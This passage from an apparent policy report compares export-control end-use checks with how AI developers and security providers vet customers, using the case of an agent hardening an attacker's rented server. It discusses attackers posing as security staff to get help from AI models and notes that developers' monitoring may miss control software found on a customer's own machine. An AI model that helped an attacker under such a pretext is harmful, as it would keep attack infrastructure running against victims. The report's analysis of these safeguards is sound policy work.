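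The decision is harder when a customer gives an unsatisfactory answer. Suppose nine in ten of the honest customers can explain the flag with evidence, and one in five of the attackers can fake an explanation. That leaves about 200 honest customers and 76 attackers without one, so about 28% of the unexplained jobs are harmful. Read literally, the "high probability" standard requires more than that. A proposal from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2004) would have lowered the standard to "more likely than not", which 28% also fails to meet. An exporter who follows the guidance would still stop at this point. A provider that was equally cautious would turn away more than two honest customers for each attacker, which seems tolerable for optional work but much less so for an urgent patch.

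### Avoiding bad news

Under the guidance, companies must not "self-blind" by cutting off information that would normally reach them. The bureau's example is a company that instructs its sales staff to tell customers not to discuss the end use. Such a policy does not protect the company from liability, and officials usually treat it as a reason for a heavier penalty. An employee's knowledge can also count as the company's, so the bureau wants firms to have a procedure for reporting suspicions to senior staff.

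A security provider could do something similar by configuring its agent to discard everything it sees outside the assigned task. Or the agent might record a control program in a log that nobody reads. It is unclear whether the provider would then "know" about the program. An agent is not an employee, and although the guidance mentions computing services for training AI, it doesn't address what an AI system observes. But the log is the provider's own record, so a regulator might not need to decide what an agent can know, and the provider would be unwise to rely on nobody having read it.

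Under the guidance, the duty to inquire begins with information that comes to the firm, so the firm doesn't have to search every customer's files. This fits the narrower check described earlier, limited to what an agent sees while patching. A provider that keeps its agent out of customers' databases for privacy isn't obviously self-blinding, since reading them was never part of the job. If the provider stopped its agent from listing running programs after those lists had begun to reveal control software, that would be much harder to defend.

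### Red flags for a security job

The January 2026 text of the guidance has 29 red flags. One, on renting out computing power to train AI models, depends on an export classification for model weights that the bureau has since abolished, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) suspends the last flag, on buyers with blacklisted owners, until 10 January 2027. Several of the other flags have reasonable equivalents in security services.

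| Red flag for an exporter | Equivalent for a security provider |
|---|---|
| The buyer is reluctant to discuss the end use | The customer will not say what the server runs |
| The product does not fit the buyer's business, as when a small bakery orders several sophisticated lasers | A dental practice wants forty servers hardened in six countries |
| The buyer declines routine installation or maintenance | The customer wants patches but forbids the agent to list running programs, which it needs to do to confirm that they worked |
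| The final destination is a freight forwarder | A contractor names a server reseller as the user and cannot say who rents the machine |
| A new customer requests something designed for a customer that is now on a government blacklist | A new account wants the same unusual configuration and login keys as a customer the provider dropped for running attacks |
| Someone has altered the item since export for a more advanced use | On a return visit, the website has gone and the server is running something else |

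The repeated login key is probably the strongest of these red flags. An attacker can invent a new name and business in an afternoon, but may well keep using the same keys and scripts. The key is more suspicious if the customer asks the agent to install it than if it is already on the machine, because an intruder may have put it there. Reluctance to discuss the end use is much weaker evidence, because people with good reasons for privacy are reluctant too.

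Other flags do not carry over to security agents. Nothing is shipped, so strange routes, vague delivery dates and unsuitable packaging have no counterpart. A country's level of technology doesn't help identify suspicious buyers either, since ordinary servers are useful everywhere. A buyer who doesn't know what an expensive laser can do is suspicious, but the same test for security agents would mostly flag legitimate customers, such as a dentist who hires an agent because they know little about security.

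In May 2025 the bureau issued separate guidance on the diversion of advanced AI chips. One warning sign is a customer that had never received such chips before October 2022, when the United States imposed broad restrictions on sales to China. Another is a data centre that cannot confirm it has the power, cooling and space to run the chips. The bureau also advises exporters to check when the customer was incorporated and where its parent company is based.

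The question about power and cooling is a good model for security work because it checks the customer's story against something physical. An agent can similarly check a supposed online shop by looking for shop software. The incorporation date is less helpful in security work than in chip exports, where smugglers had a reason to set up new companies after a particular ban. People start both honest businesses and attacks all the time, so a recent date doesn't help tell them apart.

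### Rules triggered by the end use

Most export controls begin with a list of goods, but a few depend on what the buyer will do. One of these, written with computer attacks in mind, limits License Exception ACE, which lets exporters ship certain "cybersecurity items" without applying for a licence. The items are mainly products for creating, controlling or delivering intrusion software, and equipment for monitoring internet traffic. Under the text in force in August 2026, published in the eCFR as *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, exporters cannot use the exception if they know or have reason to know that the item will affect information systems "without authorization by the owner, operator, or administrator". *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule* (Soliman, De and Nadadur, 2022) describes how the Bureau of Industry and Security added a matching condition to the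 exception for encryption products to close a potential loophole.

Unlike the AI developers' checks on authority, this condition depends on the consent of the people whose systems are affected.

In some countries, including China, ACE also lets banks, insurers and hospitals receive many cybersecurity items without the licence that most other private customers need. This crudely allows for different base rates of misuse between types of customer. The end-use condition still applies to the favoured customers.

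But ACE has little effect on hardening, because a patch for a web server is not a cybersecurity item. The control list expressly excludes software that only delivers updates with the permission of the receiving system's owner, unless the updated program is itself an intrusion tool or one of the controlled products. The agent could therefore patch the attacker's web server without triggering the control, but the exclusion might not cover an update to the attacker's own control program.

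Article 5 of the European Union's Regulation 2021/821 covers cyber-surveillance items that are not on the EU's control list. An exporter needs authorisation if the national authority has warned it that the items may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. If the exporter's own due diligence reveals such an intention, it must notify the authority, which decides whether to require authorisation.

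However, the definition covers only items specially designed for covert surveillance of people through data from information and telecommunications systems. A security update does not meet this definition, and the regulation's preamble treats network security as generally free of this risk. A separate article covers technical assistance, including maintenance, but its EU-wide requirement applies to listed items and mainly to weapons or military uses. If a European provider's agent hardened the server behind a foreign government's spyware, the work would probably fall outside Article 5, even if exporting the spyware would fall within it.

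The American rule on "support" by US persons is the most relevant to services, because it can apply when no goods change hands. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control Policy*, it prohibits specific activities in support of certain nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons uses, and of certain military-intelligence uses and users. The bureau added military intelligence in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021). "Support" includes performing any contract or service that the person knows may assist one of those uses or users. The person here is the company or its staff, since the agent has no legal standing of its own.

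### Whether these rules reach remote hardening

Suppose an American provider's agent hardens the rented server, which is in another country and belongs to an ordinary criminal. Whether the provider has exported anything depends on what the agent leaves on the server. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that sending software abroad has long counted as an export. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has historically held that letting foreigners use software on an American server is not an export, provided they cannot download it and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology.

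An agent that makes the server fetch an update from its Linux distributor probably exports nothing. Uploading the provider's own monitoring program is an export, but such a program would need no licence for most destinations and customers. Ordinary computer crime is not one of the end uses that would make a licence necessary. Export law therefore almost certainly allows the job, even if the provider knows what the server is for, though criminal law may well prohibit it.

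The answer changes if the customer belongs to the military intelligence service of a country the rule covers. Maintaining that customer's servers appears to be "support" on the plain words of the rule, but this is an interpretation, because the bureau has not publicly applied the rule to an AI agent doing security work. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, note the bureau's position that Americans may need a licence to provide services for training AI models if they know that the work will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence for companies based in arms-embargoed countries. This is a fairly close precedent because training a model on rented computers, like patching a server, does not involve shipping goods.

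Hackers who work for a civilian intelligence service are harder to classify. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) proposes covering intelligence end users more generally, along with military ones. Even the wider controls would not cover a ransomware gang without government backing.

Blacklists can do more than end-use rules here, but their effect depends on which list the customer is on. The Bureau of Industry and Security's lists mainly restrict the supply of items. In its advice to banks, the bureau (2024) accepts that a listed company may still receive financial services, although it recommends that banks give the listing heavy weight. Treasury sanctions generally prohibit Americans from providing any services to a sanctioned company. The Treasury sanctioned Integrity Technology Group, the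 company behind the Raptor Train network, in January 2025, so an American provider would need permission even to harden the company's payroll server.

Export law may also apply to a hardening job because of the hardware. Two of the bureau's red flags concern requests to service, install, upgrade or otherwise maintain an item whose export may have been illegal, or that someone has altered for a restricted use. A server full of smuggled AI chips is one example. Whether updating its operating system counts as maintaining the chips is debatable, but the wording is broad. Oddly, an agent might be forbidden to patch a harmless server with smuggled chips in it, but free under export law to patch the criminal's command-and-control server.

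The treatment of remote services is changing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, requires exporters to get a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre that will supply significant computing power to companies based in Macau, China or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster point out that the rule also applies when a data centre begins supplying such customers after the chips have arrived. This resembles a server whose purpose changes between an agent's visits. But the threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so the rule would not cover a command-and-control server, which needs no such chips.

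The US government has also restricted access to AI models themselves. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. A security agent built on those models would have stopped working for legitimate customers as well as attackers. Establishing what each user's servers were for would have been considerably harder than establishing which users were foreign.

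### Pairing a declaration with a check on the business

Avellar and Grunewald propose making end-use declarations for AI chips less dependent on trust. The customer would declare its line of business, what it plans to run and in which regions, and would acknowledge the prohibited uses. An accredited auditor, ideally with local expertise, would then compare the declaration with company registers, annual reports and financial statements. If they matched, the auditor would send a standard attestation to an online platform run by BIS. A biology laboratory that used an unusually large amount of computing power, for example, might raise a red flag.

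They rate the method's effectiveness as low because a sophisticated buyer can set up or buy a front company whose business would justify the purchase. They therefore recommend it for countries where diversion is less likely, or as one of several layers. They think every layer can be evaded, but each adds some expense and difficulty, and these compound.

A provider could easily copy this check, and it would catch the dental practice with forty servers, but a flag would be a poor reason to refuse anyone. Suppose the check caught 20% of attackers and wrongly flagged 5% of honest customers. In the hypothetical case of 100,000 jobs with 100 harmful ones, it would flag about 5,000 jobs, of which 20, or one in 250, would be harmful. That rate might justify a polite question at the start of a job, but hardly anything more.

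Layers also help less when the same deception defeats several of them. A front company has a registered business, a named director and a declaration that matches both, so it may pass an identity check, a business check and a paperwork review with no extra effort. The three methods that Avellar and Grunewald rate highest all test the chips instead. In one, inspectors visit the data centre. In another, the owner must return a randomly chosen chip within a day or two. In the third, trusted servers estimate a chip's location from how quickly it responds. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but the reasoning applies to servers too. An agent can inspect a server without anyone travelling, because it is already logged in.

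A purchase threshold would not work for security services. Avellar and Grunewald suggest limiting the burden by checking only customers who buy more than a certain amount of computing power, but they concede that even some of the most worrying uses of AI chips may not need exceptional amounts. Attack infrastructure needs far less, and a command-and-control server may be among the cheapest machines a hosting company rents out. A provider that checked only its large accounts, such as hospitals and banks, would therefore miss attackers.

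Under their separate proposal to audit how much computing power each customer receives, cloud companies would share information, as banks do to detect fraud, because a customer could stay below each company's limit by using several companies. The same reasoning supports the exchange of warning signs between security providers discussed earlier.

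## How AI companies vet customers for security work

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all let approved customers do security work that their models would otherwise refuse. The companies' ordinary safeguards also hinder honest security staff, and many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Each company wrote its own entry rules, which are the closest thing AI developers have to the certificates and red flags of export law.

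Anthropic and OpenAI vet customers according to how dangerous the requested technique is, so vetting begins with riskier requests, such as a working exploit. Anthropic lets anyone patch known flaws, and OpenAI lists patching among the intended uses of its standard models. An attacker could therefore probably get a rented command-and-control server patched without applying for vetted access, because hardening a server requires no dangerous technique.

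The programmes still matter for end-use verification, because a firm that does security work for others needs approval before its agents can use the less restricted models on a client's behalf. When the firm applies, the developer can ask whose servers it will work on and what those servers do.

### Who the customer is

As of early December 2026, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three tiers. The lowest, Defense Access, covers work such as incident response, malware analysis and confirming reported vulnerabilities. Anthropic asks individuals for a passport or similar document, and sometimes a live selfie, and asks organisations for their legal name, address and registration number. Applicants also describe their security work, and organisations attest that they use multi-factor authentication and replace their access keys at least every seven days. Anthropic aims to decide within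 two days.

Red Team Access covers penetration testing and exploit development. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users, and the evidence required depends on the type of organisation. An in-house team needs evidence of its employer's security programme, such as a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate (from an outside audit of how a company manages information security) or a paid bug bounty that has run for a year. It must also name its leader and supply staff certifications, published work or a redacted test report. An established testing firm needs only one item in its own name, such as an accreditation or credit for a recently catalogued flaw. A smaller firm without any of these needs two certified testers, a business registration at least a year old and public information about its services. It must also provide a redacted report, statement of work or client reference from the past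 year.

The top tier, Specialized Access, is for authorised testing of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. It allows up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews every application in depth with the US government.

Much of the Red Team evidence shows that an applicant is good at breaking into computers, but so are the attackers Anthropic most wants to keep out. The evidence is more useful for tying an account to a reputation. Anthropic prefers sources it can check independently, such as a public register, and says that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. A criminal could still buy a small testing company with a good name, but would have to buy another after Anthropic closed the account.

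OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, now called Daybreak Access, has a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for penetration testing and exploit development. In an internal test, OpenAI gave its models advanced requests such as bypassing a login (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). GPT‑5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2% with Blue access. GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, which requires Red access, completed 95%. Individuals can apply for Blue by proving their identity and using a physical security key, but only businesses can apply for Red.

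At OpenAI, a business fills in a form and then goes through a check by Persona, an identity-verification company. OpenAI then makes its own assessment of "eligibility and suitability", according to its *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* guidance. Unlike Anthropic's, this guidance doesn't list acceptable evidence, so outsiders can't easily tell how hard the assessment is to pass.

Google relies more on what kind of organisation the customer is. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) describes Google's Fairwind Program as a limited-access programme for governments and trusted partners. It prioritises defenders such as healthcare and telecommunications providers (Google DeepMind, *Fairwind Program*), and has more than 650 partners, according to KIberblick's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026). Partners apply by form, undergo a background check, and may give access only to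 their internal security, incident response or penetration-testing teams.

Google starts with groups that presumably include few attackers, much like the American export exception that favours banks, insurers and hospitals. Everyone else has to wait, though not always for long. *Google Widens Gemini 4 Carbon Access After AI Agents Verify Signal Code* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Google offered Gemini 4 Carbon to selected defenders on 28 October 2026 and had opened it to paying developers and businesses by 10 November. Vetted defenders may also get fewer restrictions, since *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) describes Google's previous model as coming to them without guardrails.

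### Whose system it is

OpenAI wants to know who is using its models, on which systems and with what authorisation, but documents can verify only who the user is. OpenAI's rules limit customers to systems they own, operate or have explicit permission to test, and it mostly has to take their word that they comply. Anthropic accepts a Red Team applicant's confirmation that someone with authority approves each test. Its published rules require only Specialized Access applicants to show that they are authorised to test the kind of system in question.

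A stronger check would be fairly easy, at least for cloud servers. Customers who reach Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud already have to run a command proving to Anthropic that they administer the cloud account they are linking. Anthropic uses this proof to decide which accounts get access to the model. Before hardening a server, a provider could use the same method to check that the customer administers the cloud account that holds it. The check would expose an intruder who had hijacked someone else's server without also taking over the cloud account, but an attacker who had rented the server would pass.

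### What the work is for

All three companies learn something about the customer's purpose from the application, and OpenAI goes furthest in making the customer legally responsible for the answers. Under OpenAI's terms, published in August 2026, a business warrants that its application is true, promises to report any material change, and agrees that a false statement is a serious breach of contract. It must also tell OpenAI at once if it "reasonably suspects" that someone is using the access for an unapproved purpose, and cover OpenAI's costs if misuse leads to a third-party claim. These terms serve much the same purpose as an end-use certificate, and reasonable suspicion is a threshold well below the "high probability" that counts as knowledge in export law.

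One rule in the same terms comes closer than any other in the three programmes to covering the hardening of an attacker's server. OpenAI counts "assistance to any sanctioned entities or identified malicious cyber actors" as cyber abuse. It exempts benign defensive work only if that work does not enable real-world harm, which keeping a known attacker's server running probably would. But the word "identified" excludes nearly everyone this problem concerns, since nobody has yet identified an attacker who rents a server under a new name. By November 2026, OpenAI was summarising its policy differently, as a ban on facilitating the compromise of an information system without authorisation or with malicious intent. Maintaining an attacker's control server arguably facilitates the compromise of other people's machines, though a provider that had only installed patches could argue that it does not.

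OpenAI ties access to a specific end use only in its government version. Approved users of that version may use it only to support an approved government mission, a government environment or protected infrastructure that a government has validated. The same limit applies to contractors and security vendors. Commercial customers have no comparable limit, although OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* form asks every applicant whether the request directly supports work for a government. OpenAI acknowledges on the form that it doesn't expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

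In October 2026, Anthropic's eligibility factors came closer to the language of export control by including diversion and whom the work was ultimately for. Anthropic said it also considered an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel the organisation to hand over access. The red flags for exporters have no good equivalent of that last risk, which applies to an honest company whose government can order it to help.

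By 2 December, the programme's page no longer listed those factors. Anthropic may still apply them or may have moved them elsewhere, but applicants can no longer learn from the page that their customers might count against them. Even in October, the factors applied only to an organisation as a whole. A firm that mainly served police forces could expect a more cautious review, while a firm that served only small hosting companies would have raised no concern on that ground. Yet the second firm's customers are much more likely to include an attacker.

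Monitoring could reveal more about end use than any of the forms. An agent that patches a server has to read the output of its commands, so if it lists the running programs, the company that runs the model receives that list. Anthropic retains participants' data by default to look for misuse, and the programme normally requires human review of automated safety flags. A reviewer could therefore see a control program on the customer's own machine, but the monitoring might not flag it, because developers built the monitoring mainly to catch people using a model against others. Some organisations are also exempt from data retention when they use the programme for internal work.

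The table gives the published position for each programme.

| Programme | Who is the customer? | Whose system is it? | What is the work for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, own systems | Documents | Customer's word, with more required for Specialized Access | Customer's word, then monitoring |
| Anthropic, client work | Documents for the provider; for a constrained product, also the provider's description of who uses it | Provider's word | Provider's description of the service, then monitoring |
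| OpenAI, own systems | Documents | Customer's word | Customer's word, then monitoring |
| OpenAI, client work | OpenAI's review of the partner | Limits that partner and client agree | Partner's word, sometimes with monitoring |
| Google Fairwind | Application and background check | No published check | Application, then usage logs |

The last column covers only what the customer does with the model. None of the published rules includes a question about what the protected system does once the work is finished.

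### Work done for clients

Approval to work on one's own systems does not cover clients' systems. Anthropic requires a separate application for each service or product, and a firm that serves customers without approval can lose its place in the programme. Anthropic divides client work into three classes by how directly the client uses the model.

In a managed service, the firm's staff use Claude, and the client receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic is accepting applications for managed services and aims to answer in about a week. In a constrained product, clients use a tool the firm has built for defensive work but cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic was not yet considering products in October 2026, but by December it had opened Defense Access applications for constrained products, on condition that Anthropic retains the data. All other products,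 such as those that clients can prompt themselves, are unconstrained, and Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for them.

An attacker who only wants a server patched fits easily into the first class. The managed-service application covers how the service runs, who operates the model and what customers receive, and a company officer must sign off on it. For a constrained product, the firm must also say who uses it. This is the closest Anthropic comes to asking who the end user is, and an answer as broad as "small businesses" would presumably be accepted.

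OpenAI limits its ordinary programme to internal work. A firm that offers security services to others has to join a separate partner programme, which has two routes that closely resemble Anthropic's first two classes: products with limited outputs, and managed services in which trained staff stay "hands-on-keyboard". Access to the model remains with the partner, who works with each organisation to set the boundaries of the job, according to Pipeline's *OpenAI Boosts Cyber Defenses with Daybreak Program Expansion*, which reprints OpenAI's announcement. Google's rule against passing on access, as KIberblick reports it, seems to rule out client work under Fairwind.

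Suppose Anthropic approves the two-person firm for a managed service, and one of the firm's forty clients rents a server to the attacker. Anthropic knows the firm and the officer who signed, and the firm knows its clients. No published rule requires Anthropic, the firm or the client to find out what the tenant does with the server. Under OpenAI's programme, the firm and its client would agree on which machines the agent may access, but the client may know no more about the tenant than the firm does.

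The private contracts may be stricter. Anthropic requires firms to accept a separate partner addendum, and OpenAI works out safeguards and controls with each partner before launch. Still, neither company tells firms in its public guidance to prepare an answer about their clients' customers, which suggests that reviewers do not routinely ask about them.

American export paperwork handles this better because both the purchaser and the final recipient sign it. A model developer could get some of the same benefit by adding a question to its application that asks how the firm finds out what its clients' systems are for. The firm, rather than the developer, would then have to investigate forty small businesses, and it is in a better position to do so because its agent already logs in to their machines. If the firm had no answer, the developer could withhold approval until it did.

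### Identifying people who rent servers

Cloud companies also know something about their customers, and the US government has considered making them learn more. In January 2021 President Trump ordered rules requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, on the grounds that foreign attackers were renting American servers. The Commerce Department's proposal, published in January 2024, would have required cloud companies to record each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment and IP addresses, among other details, and to make sure that their foreign resellers did the same.

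The department had not finalized the rule when the administration changed in January 2025, and the rule does not appear to have taken effect since.

The 2024 proposal was mainly about identity, but it included an alternative closer to end-use checking. A cloud company could ask for an exemption from the identity rules if it ran a programme to deter abuse, which would include watching for red flags of malicious activity. This would probably have caused more trouble for the attacker with the rented server. A false name, an American front company or a foreign hosting company might get around an identity check, but only the foreign hosting company would also get around a cloud company's monitoring of its own servers.

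### The case for checking identity

Developers chose to verify customers' identities because a request reveals little about whether the sender is honest or an attacker, as OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explained. A model that judges each request alone has to refuse some honest people or help some attackers. If the developer knows who is asking, it can review that customer's past requests, and a ban is harder to escape. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* described OpenAI's approach as a shift from restricting what models do to verifying who uses them.

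This argument works well for exploit-writing, where the developer has to decide whether to hand over something dangerous. It is weaker for hardening, although having to show a passport would deter some attackers. In the earlier invented example of 100,000 jobs, 100 of them harmful, suppose an identity check deters or stops 60 of the attackers but also loses 5% of the honest customers, who lack the right papers or don't want the trouble. The provider still has 40 attackers and has lost 4,995 honest jobs, or about 83 for each attacker kept out.

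The identity check also changes the results of the file check that follows. If the provider's agents look for attack tools as accurately as before, they catch 38 of the remaining 40 attackers and wrongly flag about 1,900 honest customers. Only two attackers get past both checks, compared with five who got past the file check alone. But only 2% of the flags are correct, down from 4.5%, because the identity check has made attackers even rarer among the remaining customers. Reviewers who already doubted the flags will find them even less believable.

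A provider may be tempted to skip the second check for customers who have passed the first. The AI companies' programmes work somewhat like this, since approval reduces the safeguards on a customer's later requests. This is reasonable only if approval is hard to get dishonestly. Attackers have already posed as security staff to get help from AI models, so some will surely apply for approval.

### The burden on small and independent defenders

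People who work for a large employer can most easily produce the documents that impress a reviewer. Under Anthropic's rules, an independent researcher can get Defense Access but not Red Team Access, however good their work is. Two excellent testers who start a company would have to wait a year to meet the rule on business registration, unless the firm first earned an accreditation or credit for a catalogued flaw. A state agency can set up a front company and wait out the year. Fairwind's focus on governments, infrastructure operators and large platforms excludes most small firms.

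Such exclusions matter because small firms protect many of the machines that attackers like to hijack. OpenAI itself has objected to choosing among defenders. When it announced plans to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at the company, told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers". Axios reported that Anthropic was then giving only about 40 organisations access to its Mythos Preview model.

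Anthropic has since answered part of this objection. Individuals can now apply to use its Mythos models through Defense Access, which aims to decide within two days and lets rejected applicants try again after seven. Small organisations can also buy managed services from approved partners without being vetted themselves, though they then pay for work they might have done in-house. Routine patching needs no approval, so the dentist's IT contractor can carry on as before. The burden falls mainly on small offensive-security testers. It is easier to justify there because a wrongly approved tester can do much more damage than a wrongly approved patcher.

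A provider that required similar paperwork for ordinary hardening would not have that justification, because it would be asking for passports and client references from people who want security updates that anyone can download anonymously.

### Attackers with their own models

The other common objection is that vetting is pointless if attackers can use open-weight models. These models' trained parameters are public, so anyone can run a copy on their own computer, where no company checks identity or keeps logs. OpenAI conceded much of this when it launched Trusted Access for Cyber, saying it expected many models with strong cyber abilities, including open-weight ones, to be widely available soon.

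Export control has long dealt with the same objection, which it calls foreign availability. Under American rules, an exporter can ask the government to lift certain controls if buyers can get enough of a comparable item from another country to make the controls ineffective. By that standard, controls on ordinary hardening would be hard to defend. Installing updates and closing ports takes far less skill than finding a new flaw in a web browser, so an open-weight model well behind the best ones would probably be good enough, and a short script could do much of the job.

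OpenAI replies that defenders should get the strongest models first and use the time to fix their systems. Google's staged release of Carbon follows the same logic and gives defenders a head start of about two weeks. This is a sensible reason to get good tools to defenders quickly, but it doesn't help with the rented server, because an attacker doesn't need the latest model to get the server's known flaws patched.

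Another possible reply is that the most capable models are expensive to run because, as Axios noted, they need a lot of computing power. But this applies mainly to models far larger than this job requires.

Many attackers won't go to the trouble of setting up a private model. LockBit's administrator blamed himself for not installing a PHP update, which was free and needed no AI. Someone that careless is unlikely to set up a private model to maintain his servers, but might well pay for an agent that does it every night. If a commercial provider takes the job, its agent may find the control software. The provider can then stop work and help warn the several hundred victims, who benefit even if the attacker switches to an open-weight model the next day.

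This is also a reason not to make the entry check too strict. If a passport check drives an attacker to use a private model, the provider has one fewer harmful customer, but only the attacker sees what is on the server. For routine patching, a provider could reasonably ask for less identification at sign-up and look more closely at what its agent finds on the server.

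## What inspections and diversion cases have found

For decades the American government has tried to find out what foreign buyers do with the goods they import. Officials visit some buyers and prosecute some of the people who divert goods. Records of these visits and prosecutions give a rough idea of how often declarations prove false, how buyers fool inspectors, and how some honest firms fail a check.

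### How an end-use check runs

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls these visits end-use checks. A visit before the goods leave is a pre-license check, and a visit after they arrive is a post-shipment verification. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) describes how they work.

Suppose the fruit-juice company has received its six vacuum pumps. A specialist at the bureau searches shipping records, licence records and intelligence reports for risky shipments, picks this one to check and submits it for approval. The bureau notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and an export control officer, usually based at an American embassy, arranges a date. The officer visits the factory, looks for the pumps, asks what they are for and recommends a rating in a trip report. The specialist has five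 days to record the result, and a supervisor decides the final rating.

A "favorable" rating means the company is using the pumps as the licence and the regulations require. "Unfavorable" means the officer found signs of a breach, for example that the company had sold four of the pumps to someone else. "Unverified" means the officer could not complete the check, for example because the company refused entry, the address was an empty office, or nobody could say where the pumps were.

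After an unfavorable rating, the specialist should open an investigative lead and add the company to an internal watch list, which leads to closer screening of its future licence applications. An unverified company also goes on the watch list, and the specialist may nominate it for the Unverified List, a public list of foreign parties whose legitimacy officials could not confirm.

### Two failure rates from the same checks

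The auditors counted 676 checks in fiscal years 2022 and 2023 that related mainly to Russia or Belarus. The bureau was already refusing licences to send high-risk goods to either country, so its specialists focused on goods that buyers in other countries might pass on to them.

| Fiscal year | Favorable | Unfavorable | Unverified | Failure rate without unverified checks | Failure rate if unverified checks count as failures |
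|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 143 | 2 | 29 | 1.4% | 17.8% |
| 2023 | 401 | 36 | 65 | 8.2% | 20.1% |
| Both | 544 | 38 | 94 | 6.5% | 19.5% |

The 6.5% figure covers only the 582 checks that officers completed. The rate for all 676 is probably higher, because a firm that has sold its pumps to Russia has a good reason to keep an inspector out. The 19.5% figure counts all 94 of the other buyers as failures, including any that had only moved office. If all 94 would have passed, the failure rate would be 5.6%.

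In a letter to the auditors, the bureau used the higher figure, saying that almost 20% of the checks were "non-favorable" and that this showed the checks were effective. The auditors' summary of the letter called these results "unfavorable", which by the bureau's definitions more than triples the number of breaches found. Finding that a buyer has no office is useful, but it doesn't show where the goods went.

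Neither rate estimates how common diversion is among all buyers, because the bureau looked for risky shipments instead of choosing at random. This should make the failure rate higher than average, but nobody can say how much higher, because the specialists chose shipments in different ways. One searched shipments from the past twelve months, and another went back up to five years. Most did not say whether they used the bureau's main targeting guidelines, and one had not heard of them. None carried out a risk assessment, and they searched millions of records largely by hand.

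The rise from two unfavorable checks to 36 could therefore mean more diversion, better targeting or both. A security provider would have the same difficulty interpreting its results if its agents closely examined only accounts that already seemed suspicious. The share of attackers among those accounts would indicate how accurate the provider's suspicions were, but not how many attackers it was serving.

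### Checks that nobody followed up

Officials did not always act on a failed check. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found no investigative lead for seven of the 38 unfavorable checks. Of the 94 unverified checks, only 26 led to a prompt entry on the watch list. Another 15 led to no entry, and one entry took 706 days. In one case, the buyer ignored the request for a visit and had no premises in Hong Kong, where the goods had supposedly gone. The officer recommended adding the company to the Unverified List, but nobody nominated it, and supervisors blamed staff turnover.

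The second audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026), covered China and Hong Kong. It found that the bureau approved 642 post-shipment verifications there between fiscal 2020 and 2024, when American companies made about 9.3 million exports to the two places. The ratio of one verification to roughly every 14,600 exports understates the programme's coverage, because the total includes goods, such as farm products, that export control officers don't need to inspect.

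Of the 642 verifications, 99 were still open months or years later. Officers had never carried out 23 of these, which concerned goods worth about $1.75 million. For most of the other 76, officers had made the visit, but specialists had not rated the results and submitted them for closure. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year. As a result, specialists opened no lead for five verifications and left the Chinese parties in 13 off the watch list. These two groups may overlap.

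Managers learned of this from the auditors, because the case system could not alert anyone to an overdue check. BIS accepted the recommendations but objected to the finding that its enforcement was inadequate, arguing that visits are only one part of enforcement. The auditors replied that visits are BIS's main way of verifying that buyers have not diverted goods.

A security provider could easily repeat this sort of failure. An agent can produce thousands of flags a day, and a flag offers no protection while it sits in a queue for a year. An automatic reminder is easy to set up, but the provider still needs enough staff to deal with the flags. It would be safer for the provider to decide in advance what happens to a job if nobody reviews its flag within, say, two days.

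### Visits before and after delivery

The Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 of them, about 3%, were pre-license checks. The bureau processed some 30,500 license applications in calendar 2025, or roughly 565 for each pre-license check. Nearly all the checks therefore came after the sale and could affect only later ones.

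The State Department runs a separate programme, Blue Lantern, for exports of arms and other defence articles. It closed more than 350 cases in fiscal 2025 and rated 27% of them unfavorable. The most common reason was refusal to cooperate (55 cases), followed by damaging information about a foreign party (29). In 20 cases officials could not confirm that the buyer had ordered or received the goods, and in nine they could not confirm that a foreign party existed.

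The Commerce Department would probably count most of these as unverified, so Blue Lantern's 27% is better compared with the 19.5% from the Russia and Belarus checks than with the 6.5%. The comparison is still imperfect because arms buyers differ from buyers of vacuum pumps, and State also selects its cases. Blue Lantern's results vary considerably from year to year. The unfavorable share was 36% in fiscal 2024. In South and Central Asia it rose from 16.7% that year to 50% in 2025, when the department opened only about 16 cases there.

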